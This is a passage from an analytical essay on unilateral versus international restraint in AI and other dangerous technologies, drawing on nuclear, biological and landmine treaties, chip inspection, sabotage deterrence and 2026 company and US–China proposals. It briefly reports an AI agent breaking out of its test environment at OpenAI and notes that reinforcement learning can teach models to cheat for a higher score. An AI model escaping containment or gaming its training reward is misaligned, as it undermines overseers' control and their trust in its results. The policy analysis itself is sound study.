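The size of the lead matters even more. A leader that would win 88% of the time at equal effort should pause alone once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. Its rival should pause alone only once a catastrophe is about 16 times as bad. Between these two levels, the leader has reason to pause while the follower has reason to keep going. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and summits, which show growing worry but not whether any government's fear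 has passed these thresholds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the gap between a leader and a follower changes over time. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. It would therefore need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. This supports ChinaTalk's point that a leader's slowdown also slows those who copy it.

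But Gan also found that a rule can make the leader safer while raising the total chance of catastrophe. Some domestic rules slowed the leader mostly near the end, when AI was already very powerful, so the follower could draw level and take the same risks with less safety research. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoided this problem. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The result is a reason to consider when a rule causes delay, as well as how much.

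In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a leader has more reason to pause. Two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the risk is high enough, the leader can do better by stopping until safety research or its rival catches up, even though the rival is still racing. If the rival draws level, both firms then hold back.

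In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back partly because each can see what the other is doing. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that more knowledge made a race more dangerous. The results differ largely because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, so knowledge only helps them calculate how much safety they can give up. Governments can see and respond to some of what their rivals do, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's model more realistic on this point.

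### Whether defence needs possession

A state has more reason to fear a rival's success if it can't defend itself without the technology. Reynolds thought that a state that had given up the research would have no countermeasures. The United States after 1969 is a useful test, because Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept research on defences such as vaccines.

An Army medical institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former centre of the weapons programme, kept developing vaccines, treatments and tests. The United States licensed an anthrax vaccine in 1970 and later stockpiled enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Making a vaccine requires the microbe, or part of it, but not a bomb that spreads it. About 150,000 American troops received the anthrax vaccine during the 1991 war with Iraq, which had anthrax weapons. There was not enough vaccine for everyone, but an offensive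 programme would not have solved that manufacturing failure.

The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is an imperfect test of whether falling behind is dangerous, because the United States had already spent more than 25 years learning how such weapons behave. Engineered microbes are also harder to prepare for. In 1997 Russian scientists reported that an altered anthrax strain overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample and did not get one, so the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to make the strain itself and test the American vaccine against it. The New York Times revealed the plan in September 2001, along with a CIA project that had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet.

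Reynolds was therefore partly right. A defender may need a small amount of the weapon, or a close copy, to find out whether its defences work. The Biological Weapons Convention allows this for protective purposes, though other countries may doubt the motive.

Keeping dangerous microbes for defence also carries risks. A few weeks after the newspaper's report, someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Fort Detrick institute, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. In terms of the worked example, a purely defensive programme lowers A's accident risk but does not eliminate it.

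### Defences against replicators

For nanotechnology, which Reynolds was writing about, the only evidence is calculations. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) works out how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world and how others might stop them. Freitas was a researcher at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company.

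Self-replicating nanomachines would give off heat as they multiplied. If they spread slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures, they would take about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would be hotter and easier to see. Ordinary infrared satellites could watch for them, so a state without nanotechnology could get a warning.

Stopping self-replicating machines would be much harder. In one scenario, solar-powered machines float in the air and multiply until they block the sunlight. Freitas calculated that the sky would go from 1% dimmer to completely dark in about three and a half hours. In the proposed defence, a fleet of tiny robots carrying nets would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Towns around the world would have to launch 88 kilograms of these robots from each of a million sites, about 88,000 tonnes in all. Only a state that already had molecular manufacturing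 could build this fleet, and it would have to build it in advance.

The defending robots, however, would not need to copy themselves. Freitas therefore proposed an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and reproduce on their own, and a long-term research programme on defences against them. The moratorium would give up the weapon but keep the manufacturing technology. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that designers could make factory machines safe by making them depend on instructions broadcast from outside, or on an ingredient that does not exist in nature. These precautions would reduce a state's own risk of accidents, but a rogue state could leave them out. Freitas and Merkle expect defences against such a state to be at least as good as those against harmful microbes, but they offer no calculation to support this.

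If these estimates are roughly right, Reynolds's objection is strong against a ban on all molecular manufacturing but weak against one that covers only free-living replicators. The estimates are untested because nobody has built either kind of machine.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be organisms with all of this reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise molecules largely by their shape. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them either. The scientists, some of whom had previously been working towards mirror cells, thought that building such bacteria was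 at least a decade away and asked researchers not to try.

A state that made mirror bacteria would endanger itself as much as its enemies. It might develop a treatment for its own citizens, but it could hardly treat its forests, crops and wild animals. Even a state that safely made the bacteria first would gain very little, so a state loses almost nothing by letting a rival lead. Unequal regulation is dangerous here because a careless laboratory abroad, or a group that wants to kill indiscriminately, might make the bacteria, and a government cannot reduce either danger by making them itself.

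A state without mirror bacteria could still prepare some defences against them. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules, which do not reproduce, and a few existing antibiotics are identical to their mirror images, so they might work on mirror bacteria too. A ban on mirror cells that allowed work on mirror molecules would keep most of the useful skills. But drugs for patients would not protect an ecosystem, and nobody has a convincing way to do that, with or without possessing mirror bacteria.

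Mirror life is the clearest case for restraint by one state, but we can infer little about AI from it. A powerful AI system could make its owner rich and strong for years before anything went wrong, so there is much more to gain from building one than from creating mirror life.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

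For now, the known holders of this capability are two American companies and the government they told. This is close to the situation Reynolds feared, except that the holders warned everyone else. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged people to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers and uses different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

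Other states can therefore defend themselves without knowing how the attack works. The US standards agency, NIST, has published its post-quantum standards, and anyone can use them. A country needs engineers and time to adopt them, but not an AI model that can break codes. This is the strongest counterexample to Reynolds's claim that defence requires possessing the technology.

The defence is incomplete, though, because a government that doesn't know which codes are weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. If it uses its own codes, it cannot test them against the secret method, and it may be reluctant to adopt an American standard on the word of American companies. Unless the US government or the companies share the details, other governments have to trust the announcement or find the weaknesses themselves, which gives them a reason to build their own powerful models.

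Having the models mattered more for the warning than for the defence. Without models able to find the weaknesses, the companies could not have told anyone to hurry. A hostile state that found the weaknesses first would probably have kept quiet and read other people's messages, as code-breaking agencies have done before. So a state's safety depended partly on who found them first, which is what b measures.

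The companies used this reasoning to defend their research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, and they appeared to be continuing. Because the two companies found weaknesses separately, others are more likely to find them too. That likelihood is a good reason to replace the old codes quickly, but a weaker reason to keep searching for attacks once the replacement is under way, because spies could steal any new method.

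The new codes also cannot protect encrypted messages sent before the switch. Anyone who recorded those messages can read them later if the method leaks or someone else discovers it.

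## Whether rules can be made to bind every state that matters

If a state's rivals accepted the same rules, it would not have to choose between the dangers of racing and those of delay. Reynolds and most writers who share his view think rivals will never accept such rules, or will cheat if they do. Governments have been trying to set common rules since 1946, with mixed results.

### The Baruch Plan and the test moratorium

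On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan borrowed the Acheson–Lilienthal report's proposal for an international agency that would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry. Baruch added that punishment for violators must be certain and that no government could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the agency was working.

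Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then settle the controls. Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the only nuclear state before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union, a closed country, was keeping its promise. At the end of December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

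A better order of steps might not have saved the proposed agreement. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, so the Soviet Union would have been years behind if the agreement had collapsed. Stalin had also made the bomb his country's first priority by then, and there is little sign that he would have traded it away.

By 1958 both sides had large arsenals, and a halt looked easier. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests by early November while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The moratorium rested on separate public promises, with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested four times between February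 1960 and April 1961.

In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note objecting. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August, blaming Western threats and the French tests. The announcement came during a crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the wall two weeks earlier. The first test took place on 1 September, and dozens more followed over the next two months, including the largest explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

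The United States tested underground on 15 September but did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union had therefore gained a few months by preparing in secret, but not a monopoly, since the Americans still had far more weapons. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

Two years after the moratorium broke down, the same three states signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Atmospheric tests scatter fallout, so each government could detect the others' tests with its own instruments. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the treaty held. The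 signatories could tolerate this because they could still improve their own weapons underground.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, wrote unequal regulation into international law. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear states promised to help with peaceful nuclear power and to negotiate towards disarmament.

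More than 180 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as members without nuclear weapons, although by Reynolds's reasoning they were choosing to be helpless. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before joining in 1991. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason the number is so low, because many members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb.

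Emery-Xu and colleagues give the great powers much of the credit for the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The great powers made the treaty central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but relied on American nuclear protection instead. Cheating was also less tempting than it would be if every state had to give up nuclear weapons, because the tenth state to get them changes the balance of power far less than the first.

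The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done worst where states lacked reliable protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the 1990s Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014. Moscow had controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less than a working arsenal, but other governments may still remember the bargain when offered a similar one.

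A treaty like this for AI would have a further weakness. Once a nuclear state can strike back after any attack, extra warheads add little, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the advantage from more powerful AI will level off in the same way. If it didn't, the few states allowed to build these systems would keep racing one another. The excluded states would also give up more than they did by forgoing the bomb if their ordinary economies ran on the same chips as powerful AI.

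### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that they wanted freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it planned to leave too. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country was leaving because it had an aggressive neighbour that was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

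This comes close to Reynolds's complaint, since the five governments refused to keep obeying a rule that their likely enemy ignored. But Russia had never joined the convention, and Finland and Poland still joined in 2012. They accepted the inequality while they thought war unlikely and rejected it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

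The states that left the mine convention lost little through their years of restraint, because mines are simple to make and the convention let them leave on six months' notice. A country that had dismantled its AI industry could not rebuild it in six months, so governments would have more reason to refuse a rule that required this.

### Whether a major power has ever given up something it needed

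Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which they discuss, barred nuclear weapons from orbit, but few planners had much use for them there, and the treaty restricted deployment rather than development. A government can respond in kind fairly quickly to a forbidden deployment, but it may be years behind by the time it discovers a forbidden development programme.

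They treat the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 in the same way. It limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

There are at least three other candidates:

- **Battleships.** In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap or cancel many of their largest warships and mostly stop building new ones for ten years. Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. It came to resent the ratio, gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.
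- **Medium-range missiles.** In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from each side visiting the other's sites. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile and complaining that China had never been bound.
- **Chemical weapons.** Under a 1993 convention the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stocks while international inspectors watched. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list the convention as a precedent for international verification. But Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia had declared its stocks gone.

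The battleship is the best counterexample, because admirals in 1922 thought it was the decisive weapon at sea. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the treaty limited construction rather than development, and that navies shifted their effort to cruisers and aircraft carriers. They could add that both powers kept missiles on ships and aircraft after 1987. These answers are fair, but nearly every weapon has a partial substitute, so defending the claim this way makes it hard to disprove.

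The evidence better supports the weaker claim that major powers give up a weapon more readily when they can replace most of what it does. This favours a ceiling on AI over a ban, because a state that stopped at the ceiling would still have every system below it, and it would have reason to cheat only if it expected the next system to be much more useful than those it had.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

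Anyone can copy a program, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a running ledger that would record where every such chip is, perhaps helped by GPS trackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose similar measures to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track shipments, add software to the chips that reports their location, and check that owners really scrap old ones. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.)

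Whether inspectors could find a secret project depends on how much computing it needs. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assumed, performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 12,800 chips, which would fill a large building and draw enough electricity to attract attention. Performing 10²⁴ operations in the same time would take only 128 chips, or sixteen ordinary eight-chip servers, which fit in a room.

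The higher figure, 10²⁶ operations, already misses many frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less. California's law applies to companies that have trained a model above that figure, so a company could stay below it and still build models nearly as good. A treaty that relied on counting operations would need a much lower limit, and inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites.

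The political obstacle is at least as large. A government can let inspectors count its missiles without making them less effective, but cyber weapons lose most of their value once an opponent knows about them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to resist AI inspections for this reason. The IAEA is a weak precedent because it mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, and the great powers have never accepted equally intrusive inspections. An AI agency modelled on it would have to inspect the United States and China above all.

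Inspectors might get further by counting chips and measuring electricity without reading any code. That could show whether a state was staying under a limit on computing power, but not whether it was using an ordinary data centre to write attack software.

An agency might only report violations and leave governments to respond, or it might have to approve each large training run in advance. Requiring approval would stop cheating sooner, but a government that feared the agency had fallen under a rival's influence would not agree to it. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, which is a much smaller step than creating either kind of agency.

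### Using access to a market

A large market can sometimes spread its rules without a treaty. Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company follows those rules everywhere. European privacy law changed the practices of many companies in this way.

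AI companies can often make separate versions for different markets more cheaply than carmakers can. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems built only for military use, and a laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own research has nothing to sell in Europe. The EU can therefore use market access to impose safety tests on a Chinese chatbot company with European customers, but not on the Chinese army.

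Emery-Xu and colleagues think that differences between countries' rules do little harm when the rules govern how a technology is used. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, the harm falls on the United States. But they compare one-sided limits on developing a military technology to hoping that "unilateral disarmament will lead to world peace".

The United States could use trade more directly. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one that binds both countries. China can make such threats too. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which many industries need, and Washington was still negotiating over supplies in September 2026.

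Salib's point about second place explains much of the difficulty. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead and China would have given up its chance to catch up. If both accepted a fixed ceiling instead, and China were seven months behind, China would reach the ceiling about seven months after the United States, and the lead would be gone without either country cheating. The leader will prefer an equal delay and the follower a fixed ceiling, just as the Americans and Soviets each preferred the order of steps that suited them in 1946.

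### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to bind a state that has not agreed to any rules. A state that raced for superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly" that left its rivals at its mercy. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, through cyberattacks that spoil the training or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists because data centres are easy to sabotage.

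To keep it stable, they want governments to tell one another which steps would provoke which response, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. If this worked, a state could regulate its own industry without fearing a rival's monopoly, because it could stop the rival at the last moment.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody would notice, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. The saboteur needs much of the same information as a treaty inspector, but has to get it without the rival's consent. A project that relied on better methods and fewer chips would be harder to detect. There is also no agreed point at which an ordinary AI project becomes intolerable.

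The threat would also have to be very reliable. Suppose a government thinks a successful project would be worth 20 times its cost. If it weighed only those two figures, it would go ahead unless the chance of sabotage were above 95%, and a larger prize would raise that threshold. The danger of a wider war would add to the deterrent, but it would also deter the saboteur, particularly if the rival had nuclear weapons.

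Sabotage may also only delay a project. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 war. A state that had fallen far behind might not even be able to delay its rival, because the leader's AI could be better at defending computers than the follower's was at breaking into them. Sabotage is therefore more credible against a rival that is a few months ahead than against one that is years ahead.

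### The companies' proposals for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep people in control while companies continue to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

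They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind. OpenAI said that in September it had temporarily stopped work on its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its test environment, and that this came at "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Baruch's plan answered the last two questions and failed partly because of its answers.

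OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text before it goes through later training. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers often express the same thing as "loss".

Anthropic replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that companies now gain much of a model's ability afterwards, through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training rewards success. That leaves the loss unchanged. IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's own models, next to a score that combines many tests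 of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat for a higher score. He preferred a combination that included tests of finished models, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company used a new model to build the next one.

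OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree on having limits but disagree about what to measure. That is easier to settle than the American and Soviet dispute of 1946, but any agreement between them would bind only the companies that joined. Chinese laboratories could continue, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei wants legislation but rejects a full stop because, he wrote, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

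### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump also ruled out a slowdown. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the six to eight months CAISI measured.

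On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release, keeping them under human control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said both wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted closer coordination on safety and AI that "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling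 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

These promises cover use and communication, and neither country has accepted any limit on what it may develop. An incident channel requires little of either government and could prevent a misunderstanding, so both have reason to keep it. The promise about military decisions is also easy to make, because neither side could easily prove that the other had broken it. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

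Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said that tighter chip limits and the agreement on military use did not conflict, but the chip rule makes a broader deal harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included the Soviet Union among the permitted nuclear states, and the Soviet Union helped enforce it. American chip policy treats China as a state to keep out, so China has little reason to help enforce it and good reason to build its own chips.

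ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China, because limits on computing power would probably use up only part of its lead. This is a good answer to the claim that every American rule must wait for a treaty, but it applies only to rules that would delay the United States by months. The halt that Scher and colleagues want might last decades, and no lead is long enough for the United States to attempt that alone.
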